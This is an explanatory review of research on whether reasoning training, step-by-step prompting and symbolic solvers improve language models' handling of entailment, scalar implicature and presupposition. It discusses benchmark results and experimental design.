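# Does reasoning training improve logical and pragmatic inference in language models?

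## What is being compared, and what counts as a correct inference

When a teacher says "Some students passed", most listeners conclude that some students failed. But the sentence literally means only that at least one student passed, so it would still be true if the whole class had. Logic deals with what must be true if the sentence is true, while pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, deals with what the speaker conveys beyond that.

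Sentences like this turn up in almost every exchange with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, which has greatly improved their mathematics and programming. A separate question is whether the same training makes models better at drawing strict conclusions from ordinary sentences, or at working out what a speaker means.

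Linguists sort inferences using a few simple tests. An entailment is a conclusion that must be true whenever the sentence is true. "Some students passed" entails that at least one did, so it would be a contradiction to assert the sentence and deny that. An implicature, a term introduced by the philosopher H. P. Grice, is something a speaker conveys without saying it. In a typical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan would be right to infer that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so.

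The step from "some" to "not all" is a scalar implicature. "All" is stronger than "some", so a listener reasons that a teacher who knew the whole class had passed would have said "all". Because this conclusion rests on a guess about the speaker, the speaker can take it back, and the cancellation test checks for this. "Some students passed; in fact, all of them did" is normal, whereas "Some students passed; in fact, none did" is a contradiction. A listener may also infer something other than "not all". In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she answers "Some athletes smoke", which conveys that she doesn't know about the rest.

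A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "She stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. The speaker cannot add "but she never smoked", so a presupposition fails the cancellation test, as an entailment does. Unlike an entailment, it survives when the sentence becomes a question or a denial, so "Did she stop smoking?" still assumes a past habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes this survival, which linguists call projection, as the hallmark of presuppositions. A speaker can sometimes cancel a presupposition within a denial, as in "She didn't stop smoking; she never smoked".

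| Type | Sentence and inference | Survives in a question? | Can the speaker take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Some students passed": at least one passed | No | No |
| Presupposition | "She stopped smoking": she used to smoke | Yes | Not from the plain statement |
| Scalar implicature | "Some students passed": not all passed | No | Yes |

The literal reading of a sentence is what it strictly says, and the enriched reading is what a listener would normally take the speaker to mean. The literal reading of "Some students passed" allows that all of them did, while the enriched reading rules this out.

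### How a model comes to reason before it answers

Every language model starts with pre-training. Developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across trillions of such pieces. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. After the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. To make a general-purpose model, developers fine-tune the base model on a much smaller set of instructions with good responses, which mostly teaches it the format. They then tune it on preferences, usually pairs of responses with one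 marked as better, which mostly shapes its style.

Fine-tuning on reasoning text works the same way, except that each example contains a long worked-out argument before the answer. Developers often take these texts from a stronger teacher model, which makes the procedure a form of distillation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI for which every training stage is public. They fine-tuned the smaller "Think" model on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning texts from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Distillation can also train the student model to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word.

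In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes its own reasoning instead of copying supplied text, and is rewarded when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve, while distillation can teach it reasoning patterns it lacked. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. RLVR needs questions with checkable answers. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba removed hard-to-verify questions even from the fine-tuning data used before RLVR on its Qwen3 models, along with questions that an earlier general-purpose model could answer without reasoning. A question about what a teacher meant by "some"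 would probably be removed for one of these reasons. So if RLVR changes how a model handles implicature, the change is likely to be a side effect of training on something else.

Training in tool use teaches a model to write a request in a fixed format, wait while another program carries it out, and continue from the result. The Olmo 3 developers used about 29,000 transcripts with real tools, such as web search, and 200,000 in which language models simulated the tools. For logic, the relevant tool is a symbolic solver, a program that computes what follows from statements in a formal language. The model has to translate the sentences into that language correctly, and the solver does the deduction.

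In practice developers mix these methods. Training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on both reasoning and non-reasoning data, and finally more reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. So a "reasoning model" has also had a good deal of ordinary training.

### Two predictions and three ways to test them

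*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) gives two competing predictions about the effect of reasoning-oriented training. The first is that it may help a model combine logical structure with context by letting it do so in explicit steps. A written chain of thought leaves room to consider why the teacher did not say "all". The second is that logical and pragmatic inference may both arise from broad training alone. People use "some" to mean "not all" throughout the text that a base model learns from, and a model that predicts such text well may need no special mechanism. A third possibility is that explicit reasoning might help with logic but hurt with implicature, if the model spends its reasoning on checking what strictly follows.

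The simplest test is to give reasoning models and general-purpose models the same questions and compare their scores. Morosi and colleagues did this with 25 models and found no reliable difference between the groups. But the models also differ in almost everything else, including size, pre-training data and developer. The sample includes both a version of DistilBERT, a small question-answering model, and GPT-5. The study also labels GPT-4o as generative and GPT-4o-mini as a reasoning model, although OpenAI released both as general-purpose models. Morosi and colleagues acknowledge that model traits were not evenly balanced across their sample, which limits causal claims. This much variation could easily hide a real effect of reasoning training, or create a spurious one.

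Comparing successive training stages of one model removes differences in size and pre-training. The Olmo 3 family suits this well because its Think, Instruct and RL-Zero lines all start from the same base model. The Think line goes through fine-tuning on reasoning text, preference tuning and RLVR. The Instruct line goes through the same kinds of stage with broader data, and the RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. But each stage brings new data along with a new method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that answers lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning in the Think line, but 38% in the Instruct line. Both lines used the same fine-tuning method, so a change that appears at that stage may come from the data rather than the method.

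The Olmo 3 baselines have also been exposed to reasoning data. Ettinger and colleagues included some reasoning text in the last part of base training. Their Instruct model, which they describe as a non-reasoning model, starts from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint. More than a fifth of the prompts in its own fine-tuning set are logic puzzles and other verifiable reasoning problems, though without the long reasoning texts. Using Olmo 3 Instruct as the general-purpose baseline therefore means comparing two models with reasoning training.

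Ettinger and colleagues ran one comparison that comes close to a controlled experiment. They trained an intermediate 7-billion-weight Instruct model with and without the earlier fine-tuning on reasoning text. The average score over ten benchmarks was 47.8 with it and 44.5 without it. The gain was 5.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.1 on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. This is some evidence that the benefit varies across tasks, but it isn't conclusive, because the model with the extra stage was also trained on about two million more examples, and additional training of another kind might have helped as much.

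A base model may fail a question only because it does not answer in the expected form, which also complicates comparisons between training stages. Including worked examples in the prompt or leaving them out can affect the result. Yue and colleagues gave their base models none, to avoid teaching them anything through the prompt. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave every checkpoint four.

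The tightest control is to run the same weights with thinking on and off. Qwen3 models have a switch for this. According to an appendix to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), switching thinking off places an empty reasoning block at the start of the response, and the model answers directly after it. The weights, question and training history stay the same, so any difference in the answers comes from the switch.

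Comparing the same model with thinking on and off isolates the effect of writing the reasoning text in a model that has already had the training. A model with thinking off is therefore not equivalent to a general-purpose model. Qwen3's developers trained the larger models to reason first and added the non-thinking mode afterwards, and the smaller models learned both modes by distillation from larger ones. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) avoided such models as students because, with thinking off, they might still draw on the thinking ability from their earlier training. Reasoning training can also change answers when the model writes no reasoning text. Kou and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints without letting them reason first, and the base model chose "not all" for 75.6% of the "some" sentences. After fine-tuning on reasoning text, the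 figure was 39.7%. An on/off comparison of the later model would miss that shift, since it is present in both conditions.

Many reasoning models have no setting to turn reasoning off, so researchers insert an empty reasoning block instead. When Karouzos and colleagues did this with the Olmo 3 Think models, accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school mathematics and 32% on competition geometry. They note that the models were not trained on this format. Some of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing reasoning. Kou and colleagues try to avoid this problem in Qwen3 by also stopping the reasoning after a set number of words or word pieces, which varies its length while leaving thinking on. Comparisons across model sizes are still risky, because Qwen3's smaller models and its 32-billion-parameter model were trained differently.

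### When two answers are both allowed

Accuracy suits entailment, where one answer is right, but it can mislead badly for scalar implicature. Suppose a model reads 100 sentences like "Some students passed" and is asked, for each, whether the speaker believes that not all did. It answers yes to 80 before training and to 20 afterwards. Its accuracy has risen from 20% to 80% if the answer key follows strict logic, but fallen from 80% to 20% if the key follows what listeners normally infer. The model may understand both readings as well as before and have changed only which one it chooses.

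Kou and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B with thinking on scored 1.2% on "some" and "or" questions whose answer key used the enriched reading, and 87.9% on those whose key used the literal reading. Neither score alone is enough to tell whether the model understands "some", so they record which reading a model chooses as well as its accuracy. They also vary the question, since "Is the sentence true?" invites the literal reading and "What did the speaker mean?" invites the enriched one. For some items, they also check whether the model recognises what the sentence entails and what a speaker would normally mean by it. If a model passes both checks and still answers literally, it has chosen a reading rather than failed to understand.

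Accuracy becomes meaningful again when the context determines the correct interpretation. Barb's reply about work has one sensible interpretation, and a model that misses it has made a mistake. "Some" also has a correct interpretation when the listener knows what the speaker knows. "Some students passed" supports the conclusion that not all did if the teacher has marked every exam, but not if she is halfway through the pile. Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios that vary the speaker's knowledge in this way. A model that draws the conclusion only when the speaker has full knowledge is responding to what the speaker knows, because always choosing the same reading cannot produce that pattern.

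## Step-by-step prompting across twenty datasets

Before developers trained models to reason at length, users could usually get a general-purpose model to write out a chain of thought by ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step". Early successes on school mathematics led many researchers to expect gains on almost any task that takes some thought. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, tested that expectation and found large gains in mathematics, smaller ones in formal logic and very little elsewhere.

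They first collected published results. Of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, 110 compared a step-by-step prompt with a direct answer on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. Step-by-step prompting added an average of 14.2 points in symbol manipulation (such as sorting words), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Across all other categories, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Those categories include entailment, where a model judges whether one text follows from another. Entailment datasets usually rely on readers' judgements of what probably follows, which is a looser standard than entailment in logic.

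Published comparisons differ in their prompts and scoring, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning with one that told the model to answer immediately.

| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
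| Symbolic, including logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Two of the symbolic datasets test logic directly. FOLIO problems require judging from a few sentences whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. ContextHub problems are logic problems written in everyday language. Average accuracy across the 14 models rose from 58.1% to 64.7% on FOLIO and from 41.3% to 53.0% on the easier deductive problems in ContextHub.

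Not all of these gains come from better logic. On those ContextHub problems, Llama 2 7B scored 8.3% when it answered directly, well below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers, probably because it tended to pick the wrong label. Step-by-step prompting raised its score to 47.7%. On FOLIO, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing and GPT-4o gained 17 points, but the scoring program could not find an answer in 12% of GPT-4o's direct replies, so some of that gain may come from the format of the answers.

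Step-by-step prompting barely changed average accuracy on commonsense and language tasks, and sometimes lowered it. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.9% on CommonsenseQA and from 68.2% to 66.9% on SiQA, which asks about social situations. It rose from 71.8% to 74.1% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to. The logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, may be the most informative case. They ask about arguments in ordinary prose, and accuracy was almost the same without step-by-step prompting (65.9%) as with it (65.2%). So step-by-step prompting seems to help with logic only when the problem has a formal structure.

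Sprague and colleagues split the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. They report that as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step prompting came from questions with an equals sign in either place. Kurtulush (2026) cites 95% as the overall figure in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, but it is near the top of a wide range. The share was 9.8% for Llama 2 7B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, and it was above half for 11 of the 14 models. On MMLU Pro, a harder version, the share was about four-fifths or more for 13 of the 14.

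For GPT-4o, about one in ten MMLU questions had an equals sign in the question or the response. Step-by-step prompting added roughly 23 points on those questions and 2 on the rest. But the sign often appears only in the response, so it partly reflects how the model solved the question.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

To find out why step-by-step prompting helps, Sprague and colleagues divided formal problems into two stages, planning and execution. For example, a problem might have three premises: if the library is open, the café is open; if the café is open, Ana is at work; and Ana is not at work. Planning means turning these premises into formulas a program could process. Execution means deriving from the formulas that the café is closed, and then that the library is closed.

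They had each model write a formal plan, as a Python program for mathematics or as logical formulas for logic. The model then either answered straight from its plan or worked through the plan step by step. These are the accuracies (%) for GPT-4o mini, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Direct answer | Plan, then answer at once | Plan, then work through it | Ordinary chain of thought |
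|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.8 | 39.3 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.3 | 56.2 | 63.2 | 59.2 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 59.2 | 61.7 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| FOLIO | 64.0 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 70.4 |

In mathematics, a plan alone added 6.5 points, and working through it added another 53. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps mainly with carrying out a plan. They found that a symbolic solver usually does this better than chain of thought, though not on FOLIO.

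The paper's own numbers support the conclusion less firmly for logic. On the deductive ContextHub problems, 12 points of GPT-4o mini's 19-point gain came from the plan alone. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.0% to 55.8% with just a plan, and to 64.8% when it also worked through the plan, so putting the sentences into formal notation accounted for much of its gain. GPT-4o mini's results do fit the execution account on FOLIO and the abductive problems, which require reasoning from an outcome back to an explanation.

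The usual explanation for the execution benefit is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each word piece it produces. If it must answer at once, it has to fit the whole chain of deductions into very little computation. Writing out an intermediate result, such as "the café is closed", lets the model read it back for the next step.

Kurtulush tested this idea on three general-purpose models from 2024, limiting direct answers to 32 tokens on most tasks to leave no room for reasoning. Writing out steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and a set of school science questions. Within a benchmark, direct accuracy fell as problems needed more steps that depended on earlier ones, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level. Kurtulush acknowledges that the theorem behind the idea applies only to impossibly long prompts,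 so the experiment supports the general idea but not the theorem. The experiment included no logic dataset.

Later studies disagree about whether planning or execution limits newer models, and the answer seems to depend on the task. In *SciTaRC* (2026), a test of questions about tables in scientific papers, models scored below about 49% even when given a perfect plan. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles failed at about the same point whether or not the prompt contained the algorithm. But the shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so the puzzle tests long, error-free copying as much as reasoning. On mathematics problems in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within one block of reasoning once it had a sketch of the solution, so execution is very unlikely to be what limits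 that model.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) comes closest to showing what reasoning training adds. In its experiments, a reasoning model took over from a base model at selected points in the text. Planning words made up 1.9% of the base model's output but 33.3% of the tokens where the reasoning model stepped in. Routine calculation was under-represented at those points, which suggests that the base model could mostly manage it alone. In one example, the reasoning model inserted a short check on an ambiguous clause and then handed back control. If this holds more widely, step-by-step prompting gives a model room to carry out the steps, while reasoning training mostly improves its decisions about what to do next. In everyday deduction, those decisions include how to interpret the sentences.

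### What prompting leaves open

Sprague and colleagues compared each model with itself under different prompts. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the gains they report measure how much writing out steps helps with a skill the model already has. They also excluded models fine-tuned for chain of thought from their survey of published results. Their design, like a comparison with thinking on and off, cannot detect a skill that appears only after training. Their models had already had some of this training, however. Sprague and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 and ChatGPT write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem.

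None of the 20 datasets focuses on implicature or presupposition, so the flat results on commonsense tasks provide little evidence about either. The survey of published results includes one relevant dataset, CommitmentBank, a collection of natural passages for studying projection, the hallmark of presuppositions. It was among the few datasets without obvious mathematics or logic where step-by-step prompting brought a large gain. Sprague and colleagues treat this gain as an exception and do not explain it.

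The execution account gives some reason to expect small gains here, because Alan can get from "I have to work" to "she isn't coming" in a step or two, without keeping track of intermediate results. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of pragmatic inference in English and Chinese, partly supports this. Step-by-step prompting helped most on short indirect replies like Barb's, where it added 4.53 points. Accuracy rose for two larger Llama models and Qwen3-32B but fell for two smaller Qwen models and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

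Step-by-step prompting also raised the share of errors in which the model took the speaker literally, while a prompt based on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, lowered it. So a model can get better at interpreting indirect replies overall even as literal readings make up more of its remaining mistakes.

### Why the prompt now adds less

Sprague and colleagues had to tell their models to answer immediately, because most current models reason step by step without being asked. Asking them to do so therefore adds little.

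This effect is large for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. In Sprague and colleagues' runs, the model scored 18.5% when told to answer at once and 85.4% when told to reason in steps. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 67.3% when given only the problem and 81.4% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". The two groups scored answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to get about three-quarters of the gain without being asked for steps. For Mathstral, a model that Mistral tuned for mathematics, the phrase added only 2.3 points.

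Worked examples, the other common way to elicit a chain of thought, have lost even more of their usefulness. Mathstral scored 83.8% when given only the problems and at most 74.2% when the prompt included examples from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the model by forcing an unfamiliar style on it. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that examples no longer helped the Qwen2.5 models in mathematics, though they still helped older models such as Llama 2 7B. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely changed Qwen2.5-72B's performance, so the model probably made little use of them.

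Asking for a short answer also doesn't reliably produce one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances. The models still wrote long answers about a third of the time, and on mathematics most long answers contained real reasoning steps. So the researchers added a second kind of direct answer, in which they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 more word pieces.

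The choice between these two baselines greatly changed the results. Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of the 36 models studied. On MATH, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. The first gain measures the effect of the prompt, while the second is closer to the effect of the steps themselves. On the varied tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points.

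In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines also reversed which model gained more. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop models from reasoning in their direct answers. Sprague and colleagues' gains are probably less affected by this problem than most, because they checked where the answer appeared and report that it came within the first 60 characters. But forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply makes some models answer oddly.

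The same problem affects comparisons with thinking on and off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), a judge model found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that Qwen3 models gave to mathematics and science questions with thinking off. Even after an empty reasoning block, the model can reason in the answer itself. A fair test of thinking therefore has to limit the length of the answer as well, or at least report it.

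The split between kinds of task seems to extend beyond step-by-step prompting. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), which summarises the OptimalThinkingBench benchmark, extra thinking generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, formal logic and strategic games, but does little for simple factual questions and sometimes hurts. Knowledge questions that take several steps can benefit more. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), turning thinking on raised accuracy for most models on two knowledge tests, with clearer gains on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts.

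## Handing the deduction to a symbolic solver

If chain of thought helps mainly by letting a model carry out deductions, a symbolic solver should do that part better, leaving the model only to translate the problem. Logic-LM (Pan et al., 2023) and LINC (Olausson et al., 2023) gave this approach its usual form.

In Logic-LM, the model translates the whole problem and sends the translation to one of several solvers. If the solver can't run it, the model uses the error message to correct it. LINC translates each problem several times into first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". It sends each translation to a theorem prover and takes the most common answer. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, point out that both systems commit to translating the whole problem, so one bad clause can ruin the translation.

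### From clues to solution

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) uses a small puzzle to show models how to write such translations. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses 1 to 3, counted from left to right. Each has a different lunch (spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza) and a different favourite colour (yellow, white or red). The translation treats each of these nine names, lunches and colours as a variable whose value is a house number, so "Peter = 2" means that Peter lives in house 2. Each clue becomes a short formula, where "abs" gives the distance between two houses.

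| Clue | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. The people who like red and yellow are neighbours | abs(red − yellow) = 1 |
| 2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow | spaghetti = yellow |
| 3. The pizza eater and the person who likes red are neighbours | abs(pizza − red) = 1 |
| 4. Peter lives directly left of the spaghetti eater | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| 5. Eric eats spaghetti | spaghetti = Eric |

The program also needs the rule that no two people, lunches or colours share a house, which the puzzle states outright.

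The solver searches the 216 ways to fill the houses by trying a value and backtracking when it violates a formula. Clues 2 and 5 put Eric, spaghetti and yellow in the same house. That house can't be house 1, because Peter lives to its left. If it were house 2, red would be in house 1 or 3, and pizza would have to be in house 2 with the spaghetti. So Eric lives in house 3 with spaghetti and yellow, Peter in house 2 with grilled cheese and red, and Arnold in house 1 with pizza and white.

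The solver can return a wrong answer if the model mistranslates a clue. Suppose the model wrote clue 4 as "Peter < spaghetti", which means somewhere to the left, not directly to the left. Peter could then live in house 1 or house 2, and a program that prints the first arrangement it finds might print the wrong one. If the model instead put Peter directly to the right, the only arrangement that fit would be the mirror image of the correct one, and the solver would return it with no error message.

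Even here, translation takes some interpretation. In the original puzzle, clue 5 reads "The person who loves the spaghetti eater is Eric". Taken literally, that means Eric loves whoever eats spaghetti. The program by He and Wang treats the clue as meaning that Eric eats spaghetti, as any puzzle solver would.

### Where a solver helped GPT-4o

He and Wang tested GPT-4o on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles like this one with two to six houses and two to six features per house. They also used two harder versions of the school mathematics set GSM8K. GSM-Hard has very large numbers, and in GSM-Reversed the model is given the answer and must find a missing quantity. They took another 300 questions from EntailmentBank, where the model must give a conclusion that follows from a list of ordinary sentences.

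GPT-4o wrote its programs in Prolog, a programming language built around facts and rules, or in Python with a library that solves constraints or equations. After a syntax error, it could try again up to ten times. In some runs, the prompt included a worked example that turned each sentence of a problem into a line of code. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Prolog, no example | Prolog, one example | Python, no example | Python, one example |
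|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, all | 28.2 | 28.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 71.7 |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 | – | – | – |

The best solver result on ZebraLogic is 43.5 points above chain of thought, but Python access added only about 10 points without a worked example. Without one, GPT-4o tended to write code that worked through the puzzle in order, skipping steps and doing some of the deduction itself. With the example, it wrote down the clues and left the search to the solver. Most of the gain therefore came from showing the model how to use the solver.

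The gain was largest on medium-sized puzzles. With four houses and four features, accuracy rose from 12.5% with chain of thought to 75% with Python. With six of each, it rose only from 0% to 12.5%. Translation errors probably explain much of this, because a larger puzzle has more clues to get wrong. A model that translates each clue correctly 98% of the time translates every clue correctly in about two-thirds of 20-clue puzzles.

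A solver can also make up for a weaker model. CodeLlama 13B, a small programming model, solved 35.2% of the puzzles with Python and one example, more than GPT-4o solved by chain of thought.

### Where it failed

On EntailmentBank, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it used Prolog. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years and gives 25 sentences to reason from, two of which are relevant: light-years measure distance, and stars are light-years apart. Using chain of thought, GPT-4o combined these and answered "the distance between stars".

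GPT-4o translated the sentences into separate Prolog facts, one that light-years measure distance and another that stars are located light-years apart. It never wrote a rule that being located apart is a kind of distance. The sentences leave this rule out because every reader knows it. The rule GPT-4o did write accepts only measures of how far something moves, so the program can return "distance moved" or "distance travelled" but not "distance between stars".

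The drop to 27.4% probably overstates the problem, because the prompt had no worked example, whereas the 71.7% on ZebraLogic needed one. The fairer comparison is with ZebraLogic using Prolog and no example, where the solver made almost no difference. Adding an example doubled Prolog's score there and might have recovered some of the loss on EntailmentBank. It probably would not have recovered all 54 points, since the missing rules differ from question to question.

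He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs a lot of search and little implicit reasoning. They also found that GPT-4o had trouble translating sentences with several clauses and statements about what is possible or necessary. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists similar difficulties, including ambiguous references, negation and the scope of words like "every" and "some".

The chain-of-thought scores that He and Wang compare come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and CodeLlama 13B. None of these is a reasoning model, so the study can't show whether a solver still helps a model that has had reasoning training.

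### What a solver would do with implied meaning

Implicatures depend on unstated rules, so solvers should have the same trouble with them. Barb told Alan that she had to work. From that sentence alone, a solver would return "uncertain" on whether she is going to the party. To conclude that she isn't, it would need a premise such as "someone who has to work that evening can't go to the party", which the model would have to supply.

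The model has to choose a reading of "Some students passed" before the solver starts. If it translates the sentence literally, as "at least one student passed", the solver would correctly report that "not all passed" does not follow. If it instead translates the sentence as "some but not all students passed", the solver would treat the implicature as an entailment. The solver would then find a contradiction if the teacher went on to say "in fact, all of them did", even though the two sentences are normal together.

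Translating a sentence into logic can also lose its presuppositions. "She stopped smoking" means roughly that she used to smoke and now doesn't. If a model translates "She didn't stop smoking" by negating that formula, it no longer follows that she ever smoked, though a listener would assume she did. The model has to add the presupposition as a separate premise.

Researchers do not seem to have tested solvers on either kind of inference. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) examines whether models prefer the literal or the enriched reading of words like "some", without using a solver. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a related tool that uses fixed linguistic rules to work out the readings a sentence allows, then checks whether a model's formula matches one of them. That could catch many translation errors. But fixed rules about a sentence can't determine whether a particular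 teacher meant "not all", since that depends on things like how many exams she has marked.

### Reasoning models with and without solvers

Reasoning models have since scored higher without a solver than GPT-4o did with one. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini led the ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%. That is 20 points above GPT-4o with Python, though the two models differ in more than reasoning training.

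Skaisgiris and colleagues did better still with a solver and a much smaller model. The model translates each clue by choosing from a short list of ready-made functions, and the solver counts the arrangements that fit. If none fit, the model has made some clue too strict, and if several fit, it has left one too loose, so it tries again. With Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral, the system solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic puzzles.

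This check would catch the "somewhere to the left" error in the three-house puzzle but not the reversed clue, which still leaves exactly one arrangement. It also relies on every puzzle having a single solution, and problems in ordinary text may not have one.

Skaisgiris and colleagues also built ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 larger puzzles with up to eight houses and ten features. They ran two versions of Qwen3 30B, one tuned to follow instructions and one to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Logic.py is an earlier solver system that also sends errors back to the model.

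| Method | ZebraLogic, instruct | ZebraLogic, thinking | ZebraExtreme, instruct | ZebraExtreme, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 70.9 | 35.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Logic.py | 87.5 | 86.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Their system, one attempt | 92.7 | 30.2 | 43.75 | 54.5 |
| Their system, with retries | 95 | 39.4 | 46.75 | 60.25 |

The thinking version did much worse on ZebraLogic. A limit on output length is a more likely cause than the one Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest, which is that long reasoning may distract a model. They allowed 4,096 tokens per response on ZebraLogic and 30,720 on ZebraExtreme. With their system, the thinking version scored higher on the harder puzzles than on the easier ones, which makes little sense unless it ran out of tokens on the easier ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether the limit applied to solver runs, but the scores suggest that it did.

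With more room, the thinking version translated 54.5% of large puzzles correctly on the first attempt, compared with 43.75% for the non-thinking version. This is some evidence that reasoning training helps with translation as well as deduction. But training in programming may help as much. The programming model Devstral scored 58.75% on ZebraExtreme, compared with 51.5% for Magistral Small, Mistral's reasoning model of the same size.

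Models without a solver still fail at very large searches. Neither version of Qwen3 solved more than about 1% of ZebraExtreme on its own. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles in April 2026. Newer models did better in October, but Claude Opus 5.5 still reached its output limit on 14 of 50 puzzles, and 12 of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers broke a basic rule of Sudoku.

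The results are different when the difficulty lies in the sentences. Canoğlu and Qara tested five recent models on datasets where each answer is true, false or uncertain. ProofWriter uses simple, uniform rules, experts wrote the problems in FOLIO, and the ProverQA problems take six to nine steps. The table gives average accuracy (%).

| Method | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.2 | 80.0 | 65.4 |
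| Chain of thought | 87.0 | 80.9 | 65.0 |
| Logic-LM | 81.6 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
| LINC | 96.4 | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Their own whole-problem translation | 97.2 | 77.5 | 71.5 |
| Step-by-step checking | 96.8 | 88.4 | 78.8 |

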